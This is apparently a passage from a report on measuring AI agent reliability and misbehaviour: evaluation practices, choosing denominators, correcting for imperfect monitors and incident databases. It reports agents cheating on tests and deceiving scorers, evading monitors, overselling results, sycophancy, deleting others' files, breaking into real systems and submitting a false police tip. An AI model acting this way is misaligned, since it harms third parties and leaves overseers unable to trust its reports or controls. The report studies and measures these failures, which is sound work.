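In a later edition, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed than newer users. Comparing people on the same narrowly defined tasks reduced the gap to about 3 points. The longer-term users may have learned to use Claude better, but as Anthropic notes, the data leave out people who signed up when they did but gave up.

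The definition of success matters even more. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) again uses AI judges, to assess about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Among users with at least intermediate knowledge of the task, 91% to 92% of sessions were at least partly successful. Only 28% to 33% were "verified" successes, which also required hard evidence such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation. The unverified sessions did not all fail, since many users leave when they have what they need. Managers had the highest verified rate of any large occupation, perhaps partly because they are more likely to tell Claude it has done what they asked. These measures don't show whether anyone later used the code.

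### How companies check their agents

Teams that run agents for real users mostly rely on short tasks and human judgement. Pan and colleagues, whose survey and interviews drew mainly on their own professional networks and events, report several findings that sound as if they describe the same group of teams. They have different denominators:

| Finding | Share | Of whom |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey respondents |
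| People check whether its outputs are correct | 74% | 31 survey respondents |
| An AI model grades its outputs | 52% | 31 survey respondents |
| The team has no formal benchmark | 75% | 20 interviewed teams |

The 74% figure is the share of agents that use human evaluation, not the share that rely mainly on it, because respondents could choose several methods. Pan and colleagues nevertheless describe these agents as depending "primarily" on human evaluation.

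The 15 interviewed teams without a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with known answers) evaluated their systems by comparing versions on live users, collecting feedback and monitoring the system in production. Some had good reasons for not having a benchmark. One team spent months collecting and labelling data for its tests, and another gave each client a different set of tools. But feedback can come late. A team whose agent handles insurance approvals may learn of an error only when a patient's approval is delayed or someone loses money.

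It is also hard to tell whether a new model is better without a fixed set of tasks. Lu, Xu and colleagues surveyed 27 AI product companies linked to a start-up accelerator, out of 50 invited. Seventeen had low confidence that their latest update had improved the product, and 16 named unstable or inconsistent output as a main challenge. In 19 companies, developers did the testing alongside their other work. Only three had a structured set of test cases with automated evaluation. Young companies from one accelerator may be less organised than large firms, but updates can cause problems for established teams too. One team interviewed by Pan and colleagues kept old models running because newer ones broke its workflows.

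### AlphaEval's tasks and scores

*AlphaEval* is an attempt to build tests from work that companies need done. Its 94 tasks come from seven companies and cover six fields, including finance, procurement and healthcare. Researchers spent about a month with each company and deliberately left some requirements vague, as they are in practice. In one task, an agent reads 24 CVs, picks six candidates for interview, and is scored on how well its choices match the company's own.

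The best combination, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, scored 64.41 out of 100. The same model scored 53.45 in OpenAI's Codex, so a buyer needs to test the whole product, not just the model. Average scores by field ranged from 62 for technology research to 30 for human resources. Because the company's choices count as correct, a low score on the CV task may reflect the recruiters' inconsistency as well as the agent's.

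Many tasks award partial marks, so the 64.41 is not a success rate, and a report could score 64 and still be unusable. The score is also weak evidence of consistency, because only the best combination ran three times and the published result is an average, not the share of tasks that succeeded every time.

Lu, Xu and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 62.58 to 66.24 and conclude that their rankings are reproducible. But this interval is just the average plus or minus one standard deviation. With three runs, the usual formula for a 95% interval gives:

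64.41 ± 4.30 × 1.83 / √3, or about 60 to 69

The second-placed combination scored 61.85 in a single run, so the order of the top two is uncertain.

The automated judge was Claude Opus 4.6, which was also the top-ranked model. In a check of 1,000 judgements, it agreed with a strict human expert 85% of the time and with a lenient one 90%, about as often as the two experts agreed with each other (85%). It could still score its own outputs slightly too high, which matters when the scores are this close.

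### A measurement plan

A company can measure reliability with a modest amount of regular checking. The figures below are invented.

1. **Sample finished work at random.** Include outputs that nobody complained about. Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed sent low-confidence outputs to experts and also checked a random share of the high-confidence ones. The results then need weighting. Suppose that the system flags 1,000 of 10,000 outputs as doubtful, and experts check 100 flagged and 100 unflagged outputs. They find 30 errors in the first group and 4 in the second. The estimated total is 300 + 360 = 660 errors, or 6.6%. Simply dividing 34 errors by 200 checks would give 17%.

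2. **Record the result before and after human review.** This separates the model's reliability from the reviewers'. Have a second person check some approved outputs without seeing the first reviewer's decision.

3. **Sample the work that people did not hand over.** Run the system on copies of some of those tasks, without letting it act on the results. This shows whether a change in logged success comes from the system or from the choice of tasks.

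4. **Repeat the runs.** Choose tasks that matter and run each at least five times, including with reworded requests. If a task succeeds in c of n runs, the best estimate of pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of all possible sets of k runs in which every run succeeded. Nine successes in ten runs give a pass^5 of 50% for that task. Check the state of the files or accounts as well as the answer, as *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends, because an agent can give the right reply and still leave a wrong record behind.

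5. **Weight errors by severity, and limit the worst ones separately.** Rabanser and colleagues give low, medium and high severity weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. With those weights, 40 spelling mistakes count for more than eight payments to the wrong person. A company should base its weights on real costs and also set a guard that limits severe errors. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum results before the runs begin and not merging the measures into one score.

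6. **Compare versions on the same tasks.** Run the old and new models side by side before switching, and count the tasks that change in each direction. Suppose that the old model passes 180 of 200 tasks and the new one 184. The new model might have fixed 16 failures and introduced 12 new ones, in places where reviewers have learned not to look. Add recent tasks regularly, but keep some old ones for comparison. If an AI model grades the work, use the same grader for both versions, or a change of grader could look like a change in reliability.

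## Defining misbehaviour and choosing what to count it against

A system can get the right result every time by breaking rules, so a study has to record success and misbehaviour as separate outcomes. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) recorded both for 22 models on 23 cybersecurity exercises, in which an agent must break into a test system and find hidden text. Some agents instead searched the internet for a published solution or read the answer from the test's own files. The table gives the share of runs in each category when nobody had told the agents not to cheat.

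| | Rules kept | Rules broken |
|---|---|---|
| **Task done** | Honest success: 26% | Success by cheating: 15% |
| **Task not done** | Honest failure: 41% | Failed cheating: 18% |

The first row follows from the published results. Agents passed 41.5% of the exercises, but only 26.1% without cheating. A study that recorded only completion would report 41.5% success, even though more than a third of those passes involved cheating. The second row is less certain because it assumes that the 33.0% "cheat propensity" Kouremetis reports is also a share of all runs.

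Sometimes the best thing a model can do is fail and say so. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a model that was given an exercise that a configuration error had made impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test infrastructure, and set off a security alert. On a measure of task completion, it would have scored the same as a model that stopped and reported the problem.

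Evaluators who rely on an agent's own report can also put a case in the wrong cell. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, describes an agent that announced it had converted a program's tests, although it had deleted one that it failed to convert. (Code that passes its tests but that a maintainer would reject is a different matter, since it may be poor work without breaking any rule.)

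### What Gray Swan counted as cheating

In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One of the tests measures how often agents cheat, and covers 20 models. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Scores range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%, and Grok 4.7 scored 50.9%.

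Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, lists what counted as misbehaviour: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several software teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A measure of task completion would have counted this as a success because the agent had freed the space.

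The scores are averages of run rates, not shares of scenarios as Faisal describes them, since 0.8% of 25 scenarios would be a fifth of a scenario. As with an average success rate, a reader can't tell from a score of 4% whether a model always cheats in one scenario or occasionally in all of them. A buyer could deal with the first problem by keeping the model away from one kind of task, but that wouldn't solve the second. The scores are also imprecise. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon could be partly luck, unlike its lead over Grok 4.7.

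None of these percentages is a rate for ordinary use. Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios, presumably so that each one offers a way to cheat, and gave each the same weight. An organisation's own rate depends on its mix of work:

rate in use = Σ (share of work of type *s*) × (cheating rate on type *s*)

The mix of jobs can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose that model A cheats on 2% of clean-up jobs and 30% of jobs with an automatic scorer, while model B cheats on 10% of each. If the two kinds of job are weighted equally, A cheats on 16% of jobs and B on 10%. In an office where 90% of jobs are clean-up and the rest have an automatic scorer, A cheats on 4.8% and B on 10%.

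Cheating rates also depend on an agent's instructions and on the other agents around it. The strictest warning Kouremetis tried cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although warnings increased cheating in four models. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the others. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. A company that tests one agent alone may therefore learn little about how a team of agents will behave.

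Zhang instead studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, using an AI judge to check for agents that weakened a review process without permission ("monitor evasion") or overstated what they had achieved ("overselling").

| Severe cases | Public collection of sessions | Sessions at Transluce, Zhang's organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

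So even "ordinary use" has no single rate. Almost half of the severe monitor evasion in the public sessions came from one user, possibly because that user had set explicit rules for reviewing code. Many other sessions involved no review, so the agent had nothing to evade.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

Misbehaviour can also make a system measure as more successful. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, behaviour that researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its checks.

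OpenAI had tested the update on standard sets of questions, and the results were generally good. It had also run an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares their ratings, preferences and usage with those of people using the old version. Those users seemed to like the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the checks before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' unease.

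By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the update had been a mistake. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so even a rare harm could have affected many people. If the update had encouraged one user in 10,000 to do something dangerous, a rate invented here for illustration, that would be 50,000 people.

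The A/B test was a poor safeguard because the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, which OpenAI thinks probably made the model more agreeable. OpenAI then judged the model partly by the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to do well. A definition of misbehaviour based on complaints would have had the same weakness. OpenAI could still call the flattery misbehaviour because its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discourages it.

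OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to let problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a release, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence is testers' judgement. It said it would offer volunteers an early trial and list known limitations with each update. It made these commitments within days of the failure, so they can't show whether the new process works.

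### Four security tests that reached real systems

Some cases are hard to classify even when evaluators have the full record. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The incidents comprised seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic's classification depends on four judgements.

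All the prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. None stated which systems Claude was allowed to attack. If misbehaviour requires breaking an instruction, Claude might not have misbehaved. But it did go against users' reasonable expectations, because people running a simulated exercise don't expect an attack on a real company.

**What evidence it discounted.** The models differed most here, as the table shows.

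| Model | How it treated signs that the target was real | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Kept stating that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Checked, and wrongly concluded that it was using a copy of the internet; stopped when it realised the truth | Broke into unrelated organisations' accounts |
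| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Recognised a real company, but assumed it was part of the exercise | Downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic has not yet analysed this in depth | Broke into other organisations' systems after failing to abort its task |

In July, Anthropic had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. It now thinks it relied too much on what Claude said it believed. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident, editing the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, which saw the same computer output without the earlier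 conversation, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue.

Anthropic found no attempt by Mythos 5 to hide evidence in any of the incidents. When researchers questioned the model afterwards, however, it admitted possible harm more readily if they told it that no outside observer would see the answer.

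The harm was real in every case, but it was not closely related to how accurately the models reasoned. Opus 4.7 assessed its situation more accurately than Mythos 5 did, but still deleted a company's records.

Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, but still says they would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated from the internet. Both explanations can be true. But an incident log that allowed only one cause per incident would have shown no misbehaviour in July and four cases in September, based on largely the same evidence.

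### Choices in a definition

Evaluators must decide whether to count attempts or only results. AISI counts attempts, and every model it analysed made some. NIST, the US standards agency, reported instances of *successful* cheating. In the exercises that Kouremetis ran, counting results instead of attempts would by itself lower the rate from about 33% to 15%. Attempts are the better guide to what a model may do elsewhere. The model that tried to enter AISI's infrastructure did no damage, but only because AISI had built that infrastructure securely. A count of harms is more useful to a customer seeking compensation.

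Intent is harder to establish than effect. AISI uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying an intention to deceive. Models in its tests described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often wrote no reasoning about it. Requiring proof of intent would therefore exclude many cases for lack of evidence. A more practical approach is to count broken rules and record signs of deception separately. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* similarly distinguishes overreach (doing more than the user allowed) from deception. It lists 25 incidents with elements of both, and five in which the agent took steps that might have fooled a user even on closer review.

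"Severe" also means different things in different studies. Zhang counts a case as severe if it had serious consequences or was flagrant, for example because the agent persisted blatantly. Reward Hacking in the Wild's collection of 3,607 complaints from public posts, *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, grades only the damage. It rates 3.4% of them as severe and 40.7% as negligible. A blatant lie that the user caught in time could be severe in Zhang's study and negligible in the collection. The 3.4% is also a share of unverified complaints, and nobody knows how many sessions produced them.

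A person or an AI judge then has to apply the definition. NIST had people confirm each cheat it reported, while AISI compared its AI monitor with cases that people had identified. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) checked AI judges against human review of programming tasks and found them highly effective in unambiguous cases. However, the choice of judge matters most in ambiguous cases. A model's reasoning can also mislead an AI judge. One of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated.

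A high rate of agreement between judges may mean little when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose that two judges each flag 20 of 1,000 runs, but only 10 runs are on both lists. They agree on 980 runs, or 98%, yet each rejects half of the other's accusations. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.98, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the judges each flagged 2% of runs at random, 0.02² + 0.98² ≈ 0.961. Kappa is then about 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Evaluators should publish kappa alongside the number of runs that both judges flagged.

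### Twelve events and six denominators

Even after misbehaviour is defined, the same log can give very different rates, depending on what the misbehaviour is counted against. In this invented example, an AI agent manages the accounts of a company's 40 business customers. The company defines misbehaviour as any account change made without the manager's approval its policy requires, even if the change is harmless. A conversation with a customer can start several runs, and each run contains many actions. In 30 days, the company finds 12 unapproved changes.

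| Denominator | Affected | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 12 of 120,000 | 0.01% |
| Runs | 10 of 3,000 | 0.3% |
| Conversations | 9 of 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Runs that needed approval | 10 of 200 | 5% |
| Customers | 8 of 40 | 20% |
| Days | 9 of 30 | 30% |

A supplier could advertise that 99.99% of the agent's actions follow the rules, even though the agent has changed the accounts of a fifth of the customers without permission. The other numerators are all below 12 because some runs, conversations, customers and days had more than one event.

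Arithmetic explains most of the gap between the first and fifth rows. If each action independently breaks the rules with probability q, the chance that a customer with m actions is affected at least once is 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ, the same formula as for pass@k. With 3,000 actions per customer and q = 0.0001, this is 26%, not far from the 20% in the log. A rate per customer also needs to state the period it covers, because if each customer had an independent 20% risk every month, 93% would be affected within a year. An agent can halve its rate per action without behaving any better by splitting the same work into twice as many steps.

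The best denominator depends on the decision. A customer deciding whether to stay needs the rate per customer. Someone comparing two models should use the runs that needed approval, because only those gave the agent a chance to skip approval. A manager planning staffing for investigations needs the number of events per day and how they bunch together.

Published figures show the same effect. Gray Swan runs competitions in which people try to break models' safeguards. In one set of results, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, but 26% of participants (1,179 of 4,508) succeeded at least once. TIC's en la Web's *Los agentes de OpenAI y Anthropic ya mintieron en una prueba* (2026) reports that AISI ran another test 122 times and found 19 unauthorised actions, spread across 10 runs (8%). Anthropic's model took 17 of those actions and OpenAI's took two, but comparing them fairly also requires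 the number of runs for each model.

Comparisons between studies often involve an unstated change of denominator. Kouremetis compares cheating in 37.1% of *passes* with NIST's finding of cheating in 0.3% of *logs* from a cybersecurity benchmark. The cheated passes make up 15% of all runs, which is still about 50 times NIST's figure, though differences in models and test conditions may explain some of the gap.

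When many agents act together, the number of events depends on the unit counted. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the test's scorer. This could be counted as one incident, about 1,200 misbehaving agents or tens of thousands of messages.

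Anthropic's incidents give the widest range of rates. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious as the seven runs, a rate of about one in 69 million. In a simulated replication of one test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The first rate is tiny partly because Claude had no comparable opportunity in most of those transcripts, whereas researchers built the replication to recreate that opportunity. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

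## Estimating misbehaviour when detection is incomplete

Misbehaviour rates include only the cases that somebody detected. Once an organisation has settled what counts as misbehaviour, its monitors and reviewers will still miss some cases and raise some false alarms:

recorded cases = true cases × chance of detection + false alarms

A rising count can therefore have several explanations. In this invented example, a company recorded 50 cases last quarter and 100 this quarter. Each of the last four rows would explain the increase.

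| | Runs | True cases | Share detected | False alarms | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter | 100,000 | 100 | 40% | 10 | 50 |
| More use | 200,000 | 200 | 40% | 20 | 100 |
| Worse behaviour | 100,000 | 225 | 40% | 10 | 100 |
| Better detection | 100,000 | 100 | 90% | 10 | 100 |
| More false alarms | 100,000 | 100 | 40% | 60 | 100 |

A model's behaviour and the way it is monitored often change at the same time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks, whose persistence gave it more opportunities for unwanted actions. During limited internal use, OpenAI saw failures that its pre-release tests had missed. It paused access, improved the model's training and began to monitor whole runs. Any change in the number of recorded cases would reflect both the training, which should lower it, and the monitoring, which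 should raise it.

### Correcting for an imperfect monitor

Medical researchers face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. For a monitor, sensitivity is the share of misbehaving conversations that it flags, and specificity is the share of clean conversations that it leaves alone. The flagged rate is then:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

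Solving for the true rate gives a correction that epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose an AI system has a million conversations and misbehaves in 1 of every 10,000, or 100. A monitor with 80% sensitivity flags 80 of them. Its specificity is 99.9%, so it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 clean conversations. Only 80 of the 1,080 flags are correct, and the flagged rate is almost 11 times the true rate. The correction gives (0.00108 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.999 − 1), which is about 0.0001, the true rate.

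It works only if the evaluator knows the specificity almost exactly. The table shows what the same 1,080 flags would imply under slightly different assumptions.

| Assumed specificity | Estimated cases per million conversations |
|---|---|
| 99.89% | −25, which is impossible |
| 99.90% | 100 |
| 99.91% | 225 |
| 99.95% | 725 |
| 100% | 1,350 |

An error of a hundredth of a percentage point in the specificity more than doubles the estimate or makes it negative. To measure specificity that precisely, reviewers would need to test the monitor on about 380,000 conversations they knew to be clean. Errors in sensitivity matter much less. If the evaluator assumed a sensitivity of 60% instead of 80%, the estimate would rise only from 100 to 134.

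Reading the flagged conversations is a better use of reviewers' time. If they read all 1,080 and confirm 80, they remove the false alarms and no longer need to know the specificity. If they only have time to read a random 270 and confirm 20, they can estimate that 80 of the 1,080 are genuine, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50 to 120.

Reviewers also need to read a random sample of the unflagged conversations, because reviewing the flagged ones can't reveal what the monitor missed. In this example, it missed 20 cases among almost a million conversations, so a random sample of 3,000 would contain none of them about 94% of the time.

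### What zero cases can show

Finding nothing in 3,000 conversations still sets a limit on the rate, by the rule of three. The rule follows from the chance of no cases in n independent conversations at a true rate of p, which is (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit is the rate at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

For 3,000 conversations the limit is 0.1%, so the monitor could have missed up to about 1,000 cases in the million. The reviewers know of 80 cases, so the total could be between 80 and about 1,080.

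The same calculation applies to tests before release. If a model never misbehaves in 3,000 test runs, its misbehaviour rate could still be as high as 0.1% (the 95% confidence limit), which is 1,000 cases a day at a million runs a day. Showing with the same confidence that it misbehaves less than once a day would take three million runs without misbehaviour. If the test's monitor catches only 80% of cases, the limit after 3,000 runs with no detected misbehaviour rises to 0.125%, or 1,250 cases a day.

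The runs must also be independent and resemble the work the system will do. Thirty tasks run 100 times each make 3,000 runs, but if the task determines whether the model misbehaves, the test covers only 30 situations. About 10% of similar tasks could still provoke misbehaviour. Anthropic runs each evaluation task hundreds or thousands of times, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of one of the company's reviews. Repetition helps reveal rare behaviour on those tasks, but it can't replace testing a wider range of tasks.

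### Sampling more heavily where the risk is higher

Most conversations offer no opportunity for some kinds of misbehaviour. In stratified sampling, evaluators divide the records into groups, or strata, check a larger share of the records in riskier groups, and weight each group's results by its size.

Suppose that the 100 cases in the example are all unapproved changes to outside systems, and that the agent could make such changes in only 20,000 of the unflagged conversations. Reviewers read a fifth of those, 4,000, and find four cases, so they estimate that the monitor missed 20. The confidence interval runs from about 5 to 50, so adding the 80 confirmed cases gives a total between about 85 and 130. If the reviewers had spread the same 4,000 checks over all the unflagged conversations and found nothing, the monitor could still have missed about 750.

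This precision depends on the assumption that the other 979,000 conversations could not contain a case. Anthropic's cybersecurity tests show how that assumption can fail. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic looked for similar incidents in its own tests. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, as Fortune (2026) reported, and found three. In August, while collecting material for METR, staff noticed a set of transcripts with internet access that the review had missed, and these contained a fourth incident. An evaluator should therefore also examine a sample of the supposedly safe group to check whether the system really lacked access.

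Anthropic later scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents.

The search found all four known incidents, which is encouraging but limited evidence of its sensitivity. A search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still catch all four 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). All four also happened in exercises built by the same outside partner, so the search could be worse at finding other kinds of incidents.

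### Estimating missed cases from two searches

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Evaluators can use this method, called capture-recapture, if they have two separate ways of finding misbehaviour:

estimated total = (cases in list 1 × cases in list 2) / cases in both

Suppose a monitor finds 60 confirmed cases, users report 40, and 24 are on both lists. Users reported 24 of the monitor's 60 cases, or 40%. If they also reported 40% of all cases, there were about 100 in total. The two lists contain 76 different cases, so about 24 would remain undiscovered.

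The calculation assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that being on one list makes a case no more or less likely to be on the other. This is often false for misbehaviour, because a blatant case is easy for both a monitor and a user to spot. If there were another 100 cases too subtle for either to find, the lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 100, but the true total would be 200.

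The estimate can instead be too high if the monitor blocks some actions before users see them, because the overlap is then too small. Poor record-keeping also raises the estimate. If staff fail to match four of the 24 shared cases because the complaints don't identify the conversation, the estimate rises from 100 to 120.

The two searches should therefore use evidence that is as different as possible. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes an OpenAI method that uses reasoning models to find previously unknown misbehaviour from users' responses. This method could serve as the second search, complementing a monitor that looks for known kinds of bad action. But a user who doesn't realise that an agent has deleted a file may thank it, so both searches could miss well-hidden misbehaviour.

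### Anthropic's review of actions on real websites

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic published the results of a wider search for misbehaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on an outside server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee
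- using link-shortening services to get around limits in Claude's own tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

According to Park, most of the cases came to light through a review of transcripts that Anthropic began in July. The review started with cybersecurity tests that should have been offline, then moved on to tests that were deliberately given internet access. When Anthropic found nothing else as serious as the summer's incidents, it began looking for milder cases. It has since extended the search to lower-risk transcripts, employees' own use of Claude and training environments with internet access.

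Many of the known cases came from evaluations, partly because web-search tests usually run on the live internet and partly because Anthropic looked there first. The number of cases found in evaluations therefore can't show whether Claude behaves worse in them than in everyday use. Outside reports played a small part. The operator of a link-shortening service told Anthropic about the fourth behaviour, but the company had already noticed it.

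One case shows how long detection can take. Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It came across a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip that it might have seen "someone matching the description". The page did not describe a suspect, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

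| Date | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| July 18 | Claude submits the tip | 0 |
| September 28 | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| October 7 | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| October 9 | Anthropic publishes its review | 83 |

ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports the police statement, which gives the dates of submission, discovery and notification. Anthropic says it shared the finding with the police on October 8. The department called the delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the department had not known about the tip, which had gone to spam and never reached investigators. So the police had a record of the misbehaviour for almost three months but no reason to look at it.

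Such delays make recent months look better than they were. An August count of July's cases would have left this one out. If a company usually finds 60% of cases within a month, and it has recorded 30 for the month just ended, a better estimate is 30 / 0.6 = 50. The adjustment fails if detection has recently become faster or slower.

Anthropic concluded that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents. It attributed most of them to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. For the false tip, it thought Claude was probably producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone. It warned that its view of the cases might change with further analysis.

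Anthropic turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's new tools blocked every case in the review when the company tested them. Blocking known cases is a useful minimum, but developers usually build such tools with those cases in mind, so the result may overstate how well the tools would work on new ones. In a fairer test, some cases would be withheld from the people building the tools.

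The review's examples show that these behaviours occur. Calculating how often they occur would also require a count of the runs in which Claude could have done the same things and an estimate of how many cases the search missed.

### Rates from developers' logs

Some developers do publish rates from monitoring. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, lists these results:

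| Behaviour | Share of completions | Per million completions |
|---|---|---|
| Getting around restrictions | Below 0.01% | Fewer than 100 |
| Giving extra permissions to a subagent, an agent that the model itself starts | Below 0.01% | Fewer than 100 |
| Clear dishonesty | Below 0.0002% | Fewer than 2 |
| Unauthorised data transfer | Below 0.0002% | Fewer than 2 |

A completion is a single model output, so these rates are close to rates per action. If an agent produces a hundred completions in a session and cases are independent, a rate of 0.01% per completion would mean that about 1% of sessions contain at least one case.

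These "below" figures are upper limits on the rates that monitoring found, not on the true rates. If monitoring catches only one in five dishonest outputs, the upper limit on the true rate of dishonesty would be 10 per million instead of 2. Dishonesty may be especially hard to catch, because a reviewer often has to compare what the agent reported with what it did.

An AI judge found severe overstatement of results in 1.8% of the public coding sessions that Zhang studied. That is 9,000 times the 0.0002% limit for clear dishonesty, but the two studies differ in their models, definitions, units and methods of detection.

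A developer's rates are most useful for following changes over time. When a developer improves its monitor, it should run the old and new versions on the same sample of records for a while. If the new version finds 90 confirmed cases and the old one finds 60, a 50% rise in the count at the changeover would be due entirely to better detection.

### Incident databases and public complaints

People outside the AI companies usually can't search the logs, so they collect public reports. Two well-known collections, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor, draw heavily on news coverage.

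Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) argue in *Scheming in the wild* that this favours stories that are new, emotional or about serious harm to people. Technical misbehaviour that harms nobody is less likely to appear. Coverage of Anthropic's October review fits this pattern. Fortune, ABC News and Bot Mutiny all put the murder tip in their headlines, although it was an example of only one of the four behaviours.

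Entries in such a database also vary in what they cover. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) is a single entry for a study of nearly 700 cases, while OECD's *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026) is about laboratory simulations that caused no real harm. Counting entries would give the two equal weight.

Expert collections can be more consistent, but they still have no denominator. METR has catalogued 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions, and it adds more as it finds them. The total depends on how often agents misbehave, but also on how many incidents become public and how hard METR looks.

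The OECD's first entry is based on a study by Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation. They searched X, formerly Twitter, for posts from October 2025 to March 2026 that contained a screenshot or a link to a conversation, then used AI models to sort them. They were looking for signs of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, but they also counted related behaviour, such as ignoring an instruction without hiding it.

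| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search terms | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed a first AI screening | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored at least 5 out of 9 for evidence of scheming or related behaviour | 895 |
| Separate incidents, after merging posts about the same event | 698 |

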